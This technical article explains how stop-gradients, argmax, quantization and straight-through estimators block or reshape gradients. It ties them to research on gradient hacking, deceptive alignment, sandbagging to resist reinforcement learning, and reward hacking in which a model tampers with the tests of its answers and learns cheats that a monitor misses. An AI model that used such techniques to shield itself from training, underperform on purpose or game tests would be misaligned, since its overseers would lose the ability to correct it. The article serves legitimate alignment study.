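# Stop-gradients, argmax, quantization and straight-through estimators as designer-supplied ways to make a network resist training

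## Why a network might resist training, and when a parameter receives no gradient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs suit some purpose. Nearly all training uses gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to a derivative computed by the training software. A parameter whose computed derivative is always zero never changes. Programmers can cause this, on purpose or as a side effect, by including certain operations in a network. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. Argmax returns the position of the largest number in a list, and quantization replaces a number with the nearest value on a coarse grid. Both have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. A straight-through estimator replaces the real derivative with one the programmer chooses, and whether the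 parameter then trains depends on that choice.

Stop-gradients, argmax, quantization and straight-through estimators are routine engineering tools. AI safety researchers have also used them in trying to build small networks that resist training, to find out whether a capable AI system could one day resist training through its own computation. A network with blocked gradients resists training in a sense, but only because the person who wrote the code blocked them.

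### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per parameter. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of its derivative from each parameter *w*:

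*w* (new) = *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The rule uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameter values, and each derivative holds the other parameters fixed.

A network is a long composition of simple operations, so its derivatives follow from the chain rule. If *w* affects *u* and *u* affects the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is the product of the derivatives of these two steps. If a parameter affects the loss along several routes, we multiply the derivatives along each route and add the results. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how software does this for numerical programs. Any such program reduces to elementary operations like addition, multiplication and the exponential, so the software only has to store a derivative rule for each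 operation and combine the rules as the program runs.

Backpropagation is the form of this technique that trains neural networks. A forward pass computes the output and the loss from the input. A backward pass then computes derivatives operation by operation, from the loss back to the parameters. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, records a graph of the operations during the forward pass and traces it in reverse during the backward pass. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the framework rebuilds this graph at every step, so it differentiates only the operations that ran.

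A cruder way to find a derivative is to change the parameter by a small amount *h*, run the network again, and divide the change in the loss by *h*. Baydin and colleagues point out that this takes a separate evaluation for every parameter, which is impractical with millions of them, and that it suffers from rounding errors. But it measures what the function does, whereas backpropagation relies on stored rules that a programmer can overwrite. The *true derivative* is the slope of the function that the forward pass computes, and the *reported derivative* is the number that the backward pass returns. In ordinary layers the two agree.

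The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path from a parameter to the loss, so a single reported zero makes the whole product zero. If a component's reported derivative is zero, any parameter that affects the loss only through that component receives no gradient and stops training. Parameters that come after the component, or that have another path around it, continue to train.

### A network with two parameters

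The smallest useful example has parameters *a* and *b* and one input *x*:

output = *a*·*x* + *q*(*b*)·*x*

The function *q* marks the place where a designer can insert a component. Let *x* = 1, let the target be 3, and let the loss be ½(output − 3)². The chain rule gives

∂L/∂*a* = (output − 3)·*x*

∂L/∂*b* = (output − 3)·*x*·*q*′(*b*)

In the plain version *q*(*b*) = *b*, so *q*′(*b*) = 1. Training starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, with a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 1.6, which is 1.4 too low, and the loss is 0.98. Both derivatives equal −1.4, so both parameters rise by 0.14, to *a* = 1.14 and *b* = 0.74. The output is now 1.88 and the loss about 0.63. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after ten steps the output is about 2.85. Training ends at *a* = 1.7 and *b* = 1.3. Other pairs also add up to 3, but training reaches this one because the two parameters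 get equal updates at every step, so each rises by 0.7 in total.

At that end point both derivatives are zero because the factor (output − 3) is zero. This is normal once a network has fit its target, and both parameters would move again if the target were raised to 4. But if the backward pass always returns zero for the factor *q*′(*b*), no target or choice of loss on the output can move *b*.

### The gradient-hacking hypothesis

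The idea that a network might protect itself from training goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on an internal objective. Training selects a network for its performance on the loss, which doesn't guarantee that its internal objective matches the loss.

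Hubinger and colleagues illustrate what they call deceptive alignment with an agent on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to visit corner B as many times as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are training, and if the agent visits B in either of them, training replaces its objective with A. An agent that knows this can reach B three times by going to A during training and to B afterwards, but only once if it goes to B in the first episode. In their account, deceptive alignment requires the agent to have an objective that spans parameter updates, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. They describe the analysis as speculative.

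The agent on the grid escapes modification simply by scoring well. A footnote in the same paper suggests that such a model might also try to "hack" its own gradient, for instance by making itself brittle to changes in its objective. Hubinger expanded on the footnote later that year in a short post, *Gradient hacking* (2019), which used that name for a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer deliberately acting in ways that cause gradient descent to update it in a particular direction.

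Hubinger's example is a model that checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it does not. Each derivative holds the other parameters fixed, so Hubinger reasoned that any change to the objective alone would set off the failure and raise the loss, and gradient descent would leave the objective where it is. The check must never fire, since gradient descent would then probably remove it. The scheme needs no access to the training code, because a network's parameters determine how its output responds to small changes in those parameters, and hence the slope of the loss around its current position. Later work, including *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* and Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, casts doubt on whether the check would protect anything.

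The full hypothesis concerns a model that has goals and understands its own training, and in 2019 nobody had such a model to examine. But one part of the hypothesis looked testable. For a network to steer its own updates, some setting of its weights must keep one part of it unchanged while gradient descent trains the rest, and a researcher can look for such a setting by hand. Hubinger's post prompted people on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, to try this, and *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (Gao, 2021) summarises their attempt. They considered a malicious subnetwork that trains towards its own objective, and a mechanism that spoils the main network's output whenever the subnetwork does badly on that objective. The obstacle is that gradient descent lowers the loss by disabling this mechanism unless something protects it. The participants found no good example and no proof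 that none exists.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports similar failures to build toy gradient hackers by hand. It adds that the task becomes easy once something shields the hacker's internal circuitry and outside connections from gradient descent. Stop-gradients and rounding can provide that shielding, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants a working demonstration but also means the demonstration may prove little.

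### Immune parameters, behavioural resistance and the source of protection

An immune parameter is one that training does not change, whatever the loss. Behavioural resistance means that training fails to change what the network outputs, which is what matters to anyone trying to correct a model. Immune parameters do not guarantee behavioural resistance. If *b* in the two-parameter network cannot move, gradient descent can still bring the output to 3 by changing *a* alone, so the network learns the target behaviour. To get behavioural resistance from immune parameters, a designer has to ensure that the trainable ones cannot compensate.

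A model can also resist training without a blocked gradient. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and these models resisted it through the actions they took.

A designer can supply protection from training, or the network can learn it. A designer-supplied block is a component that a person wrote into the architecture or the training code. It withholds gradients whatever the weights are, even if every one is replaced with a random number. Learned protection depends on the values of the weights and disappears when they are all randomized. Gradient hacking, as Hubinger described it, would have to be learned protection, since the model's own computation is supposed to provide it.

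Gao's list of ways to shield a subnetwork includes both designer-supplied and learned methods. Structure hard-coded into the architecture and stop-gradients in the training process are designer-supplied. The list also mentions a staircase function with small steps, which passes a value through nearly unchanged but has zero slope on each step. A network would have to build this function from its ordinary layers and keep it stable, and Gao saw no obvious way for it to do so. In the comments under Hubinger's post, one reader recalled an earlier experiment with a learned method. The experiment trained a network to read handwritten digits but mistake one digit for another (3 for 8, or something similar), while driving the gradients on those digits to zero, in the hope that the error would survive further training on correct labels. The error did not survive, though the reader admitted to not having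 tried very hard.

Gao's list also includes multiplication by zero. This stops every gradient to a subnetwork, but it is useless for resisting training because it also stops the subnetwork's output. The designer-supplied components pass the value forward and pass no derivative back. A smooth layer cannot do this, because if a small change in *b* changes the loss at a steady rate, that rate is the derivative.

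### Three cases

The components differ in how the reported derivative relates to the true one.

**A programmer can use a stop-gradient to make software treat a non-zero derivative as zero.** The documentation of JAX, a numerical library with automatic differentiation, gives the squaring function as an example. At an input of 3, its value is 9 and its derivative is 6. With a stop-gradient around the input, the value is still 9, but JAX returns a derivative of 0. Raising the input to 3.01 would still raise the output to about 9.06, because the stop-gradient changes only the derivative that JAX computes.

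**The true derivative of argmax, rounding or a hard threshold is zero almost everywhere, and automatic differentiation computes it correctly.** These functions are piecewise constant, made of flat stretches and jumps. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives*, a tutorial in the same documentation, rounds 3.2 to 3.0 and obtains a gradient of 0.0. This requires no special instruction, because the function is flat at 3.2. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, considers a program that takes one branch if a number *p* is at least zero and another branch otherwise. The derivative with respect to *p* is the slope of the step function times the difference between the two branches. That slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the derivative is zero there too, however much the branches differ. The textbook calls such derivatives well defined but uninformative. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*,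 a 2026 paper on smooth replacements for such functions, observes that many functions in modern machine-learning frameworks are discontinuous or have large regions of zero derivative. A network can therefore easily contain immune parameters that nobody planned.

**The true derivative is zero and the code reports something else.** This is the straight-through estimator, which uses the discrete function in the forward pass and the derivative of a simpler function in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton: treat a hard threshold, on the way back, as if it had returned its input unchanged. The JAX tutorial builds the same thing for rounding out of stop-gradients, writing sg for the operation:

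*x* − sg(*x*) + sg(round(*x*))

The first two terms sum to 0, but their combined derivative is 1 because only the second has its derivative suppressed. The last term supplies the rounded value and no derivative. For an input of 3.2, the result is 3.0 and the gradient is 1.0. In this standard form, the estimator passes a gradient to a parameter that would receive none under plain rounding. If the designer chooses a simpler function that has flat regions, the gradient is still zero in those regions.

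In the two-parameter network, each choice of *q* leads to a different treatment of *b*:

| *q* | Value in the forward pass | True derivative | Reported derivative | Does *b* receive a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | *b* | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Stop-gradient | *b* | 1 | 0 | No |
| Rounding | nearest whole number | 0 except at jumps | 0 | No |
| Rounding with a straight-through estimator | nearest whole number | 0 except at jumps | 1 | Yes |

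Stop-gradient and plain rounding both give the optimizer a zero gradient for *b*, but the underlying functions differ. With the stop-gradient, raising *b* by hand from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the loss from 0.98 to 0.845, so the code is discarding information that training could have used. With rounding, both values of *b* become 1, so the output stays at 2 and the loss at 0.5. A small change in *b* has no effect there, and an optimizer that uses only the local slope has no information about which way to move *b*.

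## Stop-gradient operations and frozen parameters

A stop-gradient follows a different rule in each pass. For any quantity *u*:

forward pass: sg(*u*) = *u*

backward pass: ∂sg(*u*)/∂*u* = 0

A stop-gradient's derivative stays zero even when a program differentiates more than once. In JAX, the second derivative of *x*² is 2, but it is 0 with a stop-gradient around *x*.

### Stop-gradients in code

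JAX provides the stop-gradient operation as `jax.lax.stop_gradient`. PyTorch programmers usually call `detach()`, which returns the same numbers without the record of how the program computed them, so the backward pass stops there. To block gradients through a whole stretch of code, they can wrap it in `torch.no_grad()`. The example in PyTorch's *torch.no_grad* doubles a trainable number inside such a block, and no gradient flows from the result back to that number. To freeze a single parameter, they can set its `requires_grad` attribute to `False`.

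The main example in TensorFlow's documentation page *StopGradient* is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Large inputs make the exponentials overflow, so programmers first subtract the largest input from all of them and apply a stop-gradient to the number they subtract. Subtracting the same number from every input does not change the probabilities, so the true derivative through the subtracted number is zero and the stop-gradient discards nothing that training could have used.

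### Stopped activations and frozen weights

A programmer can put a stop on an activation, which is a value that one layer passes to the next, or on a weight. The effects differ, as a chain of three weights shows:

*h*₁ = *w*₁·*x*

*h*₂ = *w*₂·*h*₁

output = *w*₃·*h*₂

With the loss ½(output − target)² and *e* for the error (output − target), the chain rule gives

∂L/∂*w*₁ = *e*·*w*₃·*w*₂·*x*

∂L/∂*w*₂ = *e*·*w*₃·*h*₁

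∂L/∂*w*₃ = *e*·*h*₂

Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 2 and *w*₃ = 1, with a target of 3. The output is 2 and the error is −1. The reported derivatives are then:

| Change to the code | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Stop on the activation *h*₂ | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| *w*₂ frozen | −2 | none | −2 |

The stop on *h*₂ keeps the gradient from reaching both weights upstream of it, while *w*₃ trains as before. Freezing *w*₂ is equivalent to writing output = *w*₃·sg(*w*₂)·*h*₁, with the stop on the weight alone. The derivative for *w*₁ still includes the frozen weight's value of 2, so the gradient passes through the layer and trains the weights before it. Some hand-built resistant networks depend on a fixed layer that lets gradients through in this way.

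Engineers routinely freeze parameters when they adapt an existing network to a new task. An example in PyTorch's documentation loads a trained image classifier, freezes every parameter, replaces the last layer with a new one, and gives the optimizer only the new layer's parameters. No parameter before the last layer is trainable, so PyTorch doesn't need to carry gradients any further back. If an earlier parameter were trainable, PyTorch would carry gradients back through the frozen layers to reach it.

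### The two-parameter network with a stop-gradient

With *q*(*b*) = sg(*b*), the two-parameter network becomes

output = *a*·*x* + sg(*b*)·*x*

Training starts from the same values as in the plain version, with the same target and learning rate. The derivative for *a* is again −1.4, but the reported derivative for *b* is 0. After one step *a* is 1.14, *b* is still 0.6, and the output is 1.74. Each step now removes a tenth of the remaining error, compared with a fifth in the plain network, so the output takes 21 steps to reach 2.85 instead of ten. *a* settles at 2.4, the output at 3 and the loss at zero, while *b* stays at 0.6.

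The block only slowed training and made *a* move twice as far. If someone later raises the target to 4, *a* rises to 3.4 and the output reaches the new target.

For behavioural resistance, the designer also has to block the gradient through *a* with a second stop. Both derivatives are then zero, so the output stays at 1.6 and the loss at 0.98 for any number of steps. But adding a single trainable parameter *c* anywhere after the stops removes this resistance, because training can bring the output to 3 by moving *c* to 1.4.

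An open route helps training only if it can carry the change that the loss calls for. Suppose the network is

output = sg(*b*)·*x* + *c*

with *b* = 0.6 and *c* starting at 0, and suppose the training data ask for 3 when *x* = 1 and −3 when *x* = −1. The outputs are 0.6 and −0.6. The first example pushes *c* up, the second pushes it down by the same amount, and the average gradient is zero. The network cannot learn this task although *c* is trainable, because the task requires a steeper slope and *c* only shifts the output up or down. If the data asked for 3 and 1.8 instead, *c* would rise to 2.4 and fit both examples. With some routes open, then, the network resists some changes and accepts others.

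### Weight decay and momentum

A zero gradient does not guarantee that a parameter stays still, because the optimizer may change parameters for other reasons. Weight decay shrinks each weight slightly at every step to discourage large values. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer, the shrinkage is separate from the gradient:

*w* (new) = *w* − η·(gradient term) − η·λ·*w*

Here λ sets the strength of the decay. When the gradient term is zero, each step multiplies *w* by 1 − ηλ. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, that factor is 0.99999, and after 100,000 steps the weight has shrunk to about 37% of its original size:

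0.99999^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

At these settings *b* would fall from 0.6 to about 0.22. In the network where *a* remains trainable, *a* would rise to compensate. In the network with stop-gradients on both parameters, nothing would compensate, and the output would drift from 1.6 to about 0.59. This drift does not depend on the target, but training would still have changed a network in which every gradient is blocked.

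Some programmers implement decay as a penalty in the loss, such as ½λ*b*². The result is similar because the penalty depends on *b* directly, so its gradient reaches *b* without passing through the stop-gradient.

Whether weight decay changes a blocked parameter depends on how the software represents the missing gradient. JAX returns a gradient of 0, and the optimizer still applies the decay unless the programmer excludes the parameter. In PyTorch, a frozen parameter accumulates no gradient, and optimizers usually skip such parameters, according to an unofficial tutorial from Codemia. If a programmer instead multiplies a PyTorch gradient by zero, the optimizer receives a 0 and applies the decay.

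Momentum has a smaller effect of the same kind. Many optimizers move each parameter by a running average of its recent gradients, so a parameter that was training before its gradient was blocked will keep changing for some steps afterwards. To hold a parameter fixed, the designer has to make the optimizer skip it.

### Targets in reinforcement learning

Engineers use stop-gradients mostly to control what a network learns from a comparison. One example, from JAX's tutorial, is a step of temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. The method compares the estimate for one state with a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. The same parameters produce both estimates.

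In the tutorial's example, three numbers describe each state, and the estimate is their sum weighted by the parameters θ = (0.1, −0.1, 0). The earlier state is (1, 2, −1), so its estimate is −0.1. The next state is (2, 1, 0), so its estimate is 0.1. Adding the reward of 1 gives a target of 1.1, which exceeds the earlier estimate by 1.2. With a stop-gradient on the target, the update to θ is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, the update is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first parameter in the opposite direction.

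The second update closes the gap between the estimate and its target by changing both. Applied in full, it would raise the earlier state's estimate by 2.4 and lower the next state's by 1.2. The target contains the new evidence about reward, so it should not be lowered to match a poor estimate. A stop-gradient on the target prevents this, so only the earlier state's estimate changes.

The tutorial remarks that the update with the stop is not the gradient of any loss function. A short calculation confirms this. For a smooth loss, the order of differentiation does not matter, so the rate at which the first component of the gradient changes with θ₂ must equal the rate at which the second component changes with θ₁. Write δ for the gap between target and estimate. In the example

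δ = 1 + θ₁ − θ₂ + θ₃

and the first two components of the update are δ and 2δ. The first changes with θ₂ at a rate of −1, and the second changes with θ₁ at a rate of 2. The rates differ, so no loss function fits, and the usual guarantee that a small enough step lowers the loss does not apply.

The two-parameter network fails the same test. The derivative for *a* changes with *b* at a rate of 1, while the reported derivative for *b* is always zero and so does not change with *a*. This failure is harmless because *b* never moves, so we can treat 0.6 as part of the network's definition, and training is ordinary gradient descent on *a*. In temporal-difference learning, however, the stopped target depends on parameters that training changes, so we cannot treat it as fixed.

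Many reinforcement-learning systems stabilize the target further by computing it with a separate copy of the network, called a target network. This copy receives no gradient, so its parameters change only when the training code periodically overwrites them with the main network's.

### SimSiam

In SimSiam, a method for learning image representations without labels, a stop-gradient decides whether training works at all. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, took two randomly altered versions of each image and passed both through the same encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. A small second network, the predictor, then tried to predict one version's encoding from the other's. With *z*₁ and *z*₂ for the encodings, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the predictions made from them, and D for a measure of mismatch, the loss is

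L = ½·D(*p*₁, sg(*z*₂)) + ½·D(*p*₂, sg(*z*₁))

The encoder can minimise this loss by giving every image the same encoding, which makes prediction trivial and the encodings useless. This is called collapse. To test the encodings, Chen and He froze the trained encoder and trained a single linear layer on top of it to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. With the stops in place, accuracy was 67.7%. When they removed the stops and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. The loss quickly reached its minimum, and the encodings no longer varied from image to image.

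The encoder still trains on both images, because each term of the loss blocks the gradient through one image's encoding and lets it through the other's. As in temporal-difference learning, the stop-gradient only prevents the target from moving towards the prediction.

The accuracy test also shows that training one layer on top of a frozen encoder can be enough to learn a classification task whose labels the encoder has never seen. On top of the collapsed encoder, the same layer learned nothing. It received gradients, but its input was the same for every image, so it couldn't tell the categories apart.

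The stops do not prevent collapse by themselves. When Chen and He removed the predictor, accuracy fell to 0.1% with the stops still in place. Without the predictor, the two terms of the loss are D(*z*₁, sg(*z*₂)) and D(*z*₂, sg(*z*₁)), and each supplies the gradient that the other blocks. The gradient of their sum has the same direction as the gradient without stops, at half the size. Chen and He hypothesize that the full method solves a different problem from the one its loss describes. In their account, training alternates between updating the network and updating a separate target for each image, and the stop holds the targets constant while the network changes. They supported this with proof-of-concept experiments.

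Later work has narrowed the claim. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) found that a network too small for its dataset is likely to collapse even with stop-gradients. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) adapted the stop-gradient to a small classifier of handwritten digits that also learns a representation for each label. The smallest distance between label representations shrank towards zero without the stop-gradient. Adding it made the distance level off and left early learning unaffected, but the final training loss was somewhat higher.

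### Gradient routing

The stops in SimSiam apply to every image. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made them depend on the training example, so that a designer can choose which parts of a network learn from which data. In the backward pass, each connection from an operation *v* to a later operation *u* gets a weight α, and the reported derivatives follow

∂L/∂*v* = Σ α·(∂L/∂*u*)·(∂*u*/∂*v*)

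where the sum runs over all the operations that use *v* directly. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting one to 0 places a stop on that connection. The code needs only one line for each layer's activation *u* and mask *m*:

*m*·*u* + (1 − *m*)·sg(*u*)

The value is *u* whatever the mask, and the derivative is *m*.

Cloud and colleagues' simplest experiment used an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network compressed handwritten digits to 32 numbers. For digits 0 to 4, the masks let gradients reach the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and for digits 5 to 9 only through the other 16. A penalty on large encodings encouraged each half to specialise. The researchers then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. This decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

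The same method can prepare a capability for removal. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small language model, trained it on children's stories, and directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees towards the new neurons, which they then deleted. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They attribute this to absorption, in which the new neurons learn features that also reduce the error on unlabelled forest stories, weakening the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features. The method made the model worse on other stories, and the results were sensitive to the choice of masks.

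Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) moved the masks from activations to weights in *Beyond Data Filtering*, for reasons that the three-weight chain illustrates. A stop on *h*₂ cut off *w*₁ as well as *w*₂ but left *w*₃ free to train. Masking activations in a language model likewise alters the gradients of earlier layers, while later weights still learn from the data the designer wanted to keep out. Their method instead computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero before the optimizer updates the weights, which in effect freezes the protected weights for that batch.

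They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. When they deleted the biology parameters, the model lost general knowledge equivalent to about 5% of its training compute. The activation-masked version did far worse. Its final loss was the same as that of an ordinary model, trained without the biology articles, a fifth of the way through training.

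The masks protect weights only while the training code applies them. Shilov and colleagues retrained all of their model's parameters without masks, on a mixture of biology and other text, and it recovered its knowledge of biology in 350 steps. That was as long as a model that had never seen biology or neighbouring subjects took, and seven times as long as a model treated with a standard unlearning method took. Their model had little knowledge of biology left to recover, but nothing prevented it from learning the subject again.

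Later systems apply the idea to larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules, including ones for virology and cybersecurity. They gave each set of parameters its own AdamW optimizer so that the code could skip an unused module entirely, including its weight decay. Preventing specialist text from ever updating the shared parameters made the modules less competent, so they allowed those updates in a chosen fraction of batches. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses masks in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small router selects which blocks of parameters process each word. The method freezes the shared parameters and writes hazardous knowledge only into designated blocks, though the routers learn from all the data.

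In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied masks to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by subverting its task. They froze an 8-billion-parameter model and added two small trainable modules, one to keep and one to delete. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could tamper with the test of its answer. A monitor could detect only one of several ways of tampering. When it flagged an attempt, they trained only the module to be deleted on it.

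Adam, from which AdamW derives, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If masks make the gradients smaller overall, Adam scales the updates back up and cancels part of the intended effect. Ward and colleagues therefore had to modify the optimizer to base the estimate on the gradients before masking.

With both modules active, the trained model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. The flagged attempts had changed only the disposable module, but that module still affected the output. Once Ward and colleagues deleted it, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. Deleting a module after training without masks left cheating at about 22%. Penalising the flagged attempts, instead of routing their gradients,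 taught the model an undetected cheat, which it used about 26% of the time. Gradient routing can still train undetected cheats into the protected module, because unflagged attempts update both modules. Such cheats did not become more common during training in this experiment, and Ward and colleagues suggest that they brought less benefit once the model had learned the detectable one.

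## Argmax, hard routing and sampled tokens

Networks use argmax to pick the highest-scoring option, such as which block of parameters should process an input. Language models make a comparable choice when they generate text, because they must select one token (a word or part of a word) before computing the next. No derivative passes through either choice. Engineers can still train the parameters that determine these choices by giving the gradient another route to them.

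### A hard choice between two experts

Suppose a network has two experts, *E*₁ = 1 and *E*₂ = 3, each a single trainable number. Their scores are *s*₁ = 0.2 and *s*₂ = 0.1, and the network outputs the value of the expert with the higher score. The target is 3 and the loss is again ½(output − 3)².

Argmax selects the first expert, so the output is 1 and the loss is 2. The derivatives are

∂L/∂*E*₁ = output − 3 = −2

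∂L/∂*E*₂ = 0

∂L/∂*s*₁ = ∂L/∂*s*₂ = 0

Raising *s*₂ from 0.1 to 0.15 has no effect on the output. Raising it to 0.21 switches the choice to the second expert and reduces the loss from 2 to 0, but the slope at 0.1 is zero, so gradient descent changes neither score and trains only the first expert. With a learning rate of 0.1, *E*₁ rises to 1.2, then to 1.38, and comes within 0.2 of the target after 22 steps. The network learns to output 3 by changing the first expert, even though the second expert had the right value from the start.

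The scores are immune parameters, but the network has no behavioural resistance. A designer could add it by freezing *E*₁. The output would then stay at 1 for any number of steps, even though the network contains an expert with the correct answer. As with a stop-gradient, the designer supplies the block.

In a larger network, a small layer called a router computes the scores from its input. The router's weights affect the loss only through these scores, so argmax blocks their gradient too. The layers before the router still train, because their output also goes to the experts. This training changes the router's input, which can change the scores and the choice of expert even though the router's weights stay fixed.

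A programmer can easily overlook all this. *tf.argmax Should Not Permit Backprop Through It* (NickShahML, 2016) reported that a TensorFlow program still worked without the stop-gradient that had preceded an argmax, and asked why TensorFlow raised no error. A reply explained that argmax has a derivative almost everywhere, but TensorFlow does not define it because it is not very useful. The reply also included a test in which requesting the gradient of an argmax did raise an error.

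### Soft gates in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts language models make this kind of choice for every token, in every layer that has a router. Running only a few experts per token lets engineers add parameters without a matching increase in computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built such layers with up to thousands of experts and trained the router by ordinary backpropagation. Their router keeps the *k* highest scores and applies a softmax to them, which gives each selected expert a positive weight called a gate. The layer then multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate and adds the results:

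output = Σ *g*ᵢ·*E*ᵢ

The selection is still piecewise constant, but the gates vary smoothly with the scores, so the scores now affect the loss through a path that has a slope. For this kind of gate the chain rule gives

∂L/∂*s*ᵢ = (output − target)·*g*ᵢ·(*E*ᵢ − output)

In the two-expert network with *k* = 2, the gates are 0.525 and 0.475 and the output is 1.95. This is too low, so gradient descent raises the score of the second expert, whose value is above the output, and lowers the score of the first. The derivatives of the loss are 0.524 for *s*₁ and −0.524 for *s*₂. After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, *s*₁ is 0.148 and *s*₂ is 0.152, so the second expert already has the higher score.

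Shazeer and colleagues specify that the gates have non-zero derivatives if *k* is greater than 1. With *k* = 1, the softmax is applied to a single number and always returns 1, so the scores receive no gradient, as under plain argmax. A designer who wants to run a single expert can avoid this by applying the softmax to all the scores before selecting. The gate is then 0.525, and the output is 0.525 × 1. The scores now receive a gradient, but in this example it points the wrong way. The output is too low, and the gradient can raise it only by making the first expert's gate larger, so training raises *s*₁ and lowers *s*₂.

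| Router | Output | ∂L/∂*s*₁ | ∂L/∂*s*₂ | Effect of a step on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax without a gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| One expert, softmax after selection | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| One expert, softmax before selection | 0.525 | −0.617 | 0.617 | First expert's lead grows |
| Two experts, softmax gates | 1.95 | 0.524 | −0.524 | Second expert overtakes |

The router can learn which of two experts is better only if both of them run. An expert that does not run has no output to compare, and when the gates depend only on the selected scores, its score receives no gradient. The expert can still be selected later if the score of a selected expert falls below its own or if earlier layers change the router's input.

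This makes early advantages persist. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, which then trained faster and so attracted more inputs. They added random noise to the scores before selection and penalised uneven use of the experts. They acknowledged that the selection step creates discontinuities in the output, which worried them in theory but had caused no trouble in practice.

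### Routing biases outside the gradient

For several years the usual remedy for uneven use was an extra term in the loss, of the form

α·Σ *f*ᵢ·*P*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is in proportion to the number of tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is that expert's average score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The count *f*ᵢ comes from a discrete choice, so its derivative is zero. The gradient reaches the router only through *P*ᵢ, at a rate of α·*f*ᵢ, which means that the busiest experts feel the strongest push towards a lower score.

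Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, object that this gradient interferes with learning to model language. A weak penalty leaves the load uneven, and a strong one makes the model worse. Their alternative gives each expert a bias *b*ᵢ, which the router adds to the score when it selects experts but leaves out of the gate:

selection: the *k* highest values of *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

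gate: computed from *s*ᵢ alone

Since the bias affects only the selection, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero almost everywhere. The training code adjusts it by a separate rule after each batch:

*b*ᵢ (new) = *b*ᵢ + *u*·sign(average load − load of expert *i*)

The method lowers an expert's bias by a fixed amount *u* when the expert receives more than its share of tokens, and raises it by the same amount when the expert receives less. Wang and colleagues compared the method with the older penalty on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the larger model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 4% more than its fair share of tokens, compared with 52% more under the penalty. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also slightly lower, at 7.92 compared with 7.97. They chose *u* = 0.001 because 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly at the start and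 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later.

In the two-expert network with argmax, this rule would eventually change the choice that gradient descent could not. The first expert receives every input, so each step lowers its bias by 0.001 and raises the second's by 0.001. The scores differ by 0.1, so the second expert starts to receive inputs after about 50 steps. But the rule uses only how many inputs each expert receives, so it would have switched to the second expert just as quickly if that expert's output had been 300. Once the second expert receives most of the inputs, the rule starts to shift the choice back toward the first.

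The bias therefore has no gradient, but the training code still changes it throughout training, just as weight decay changes a weight that has no gradient. Someone trying to preserve a setting stored in the bias cannot rely on the missing gradient to protect it.

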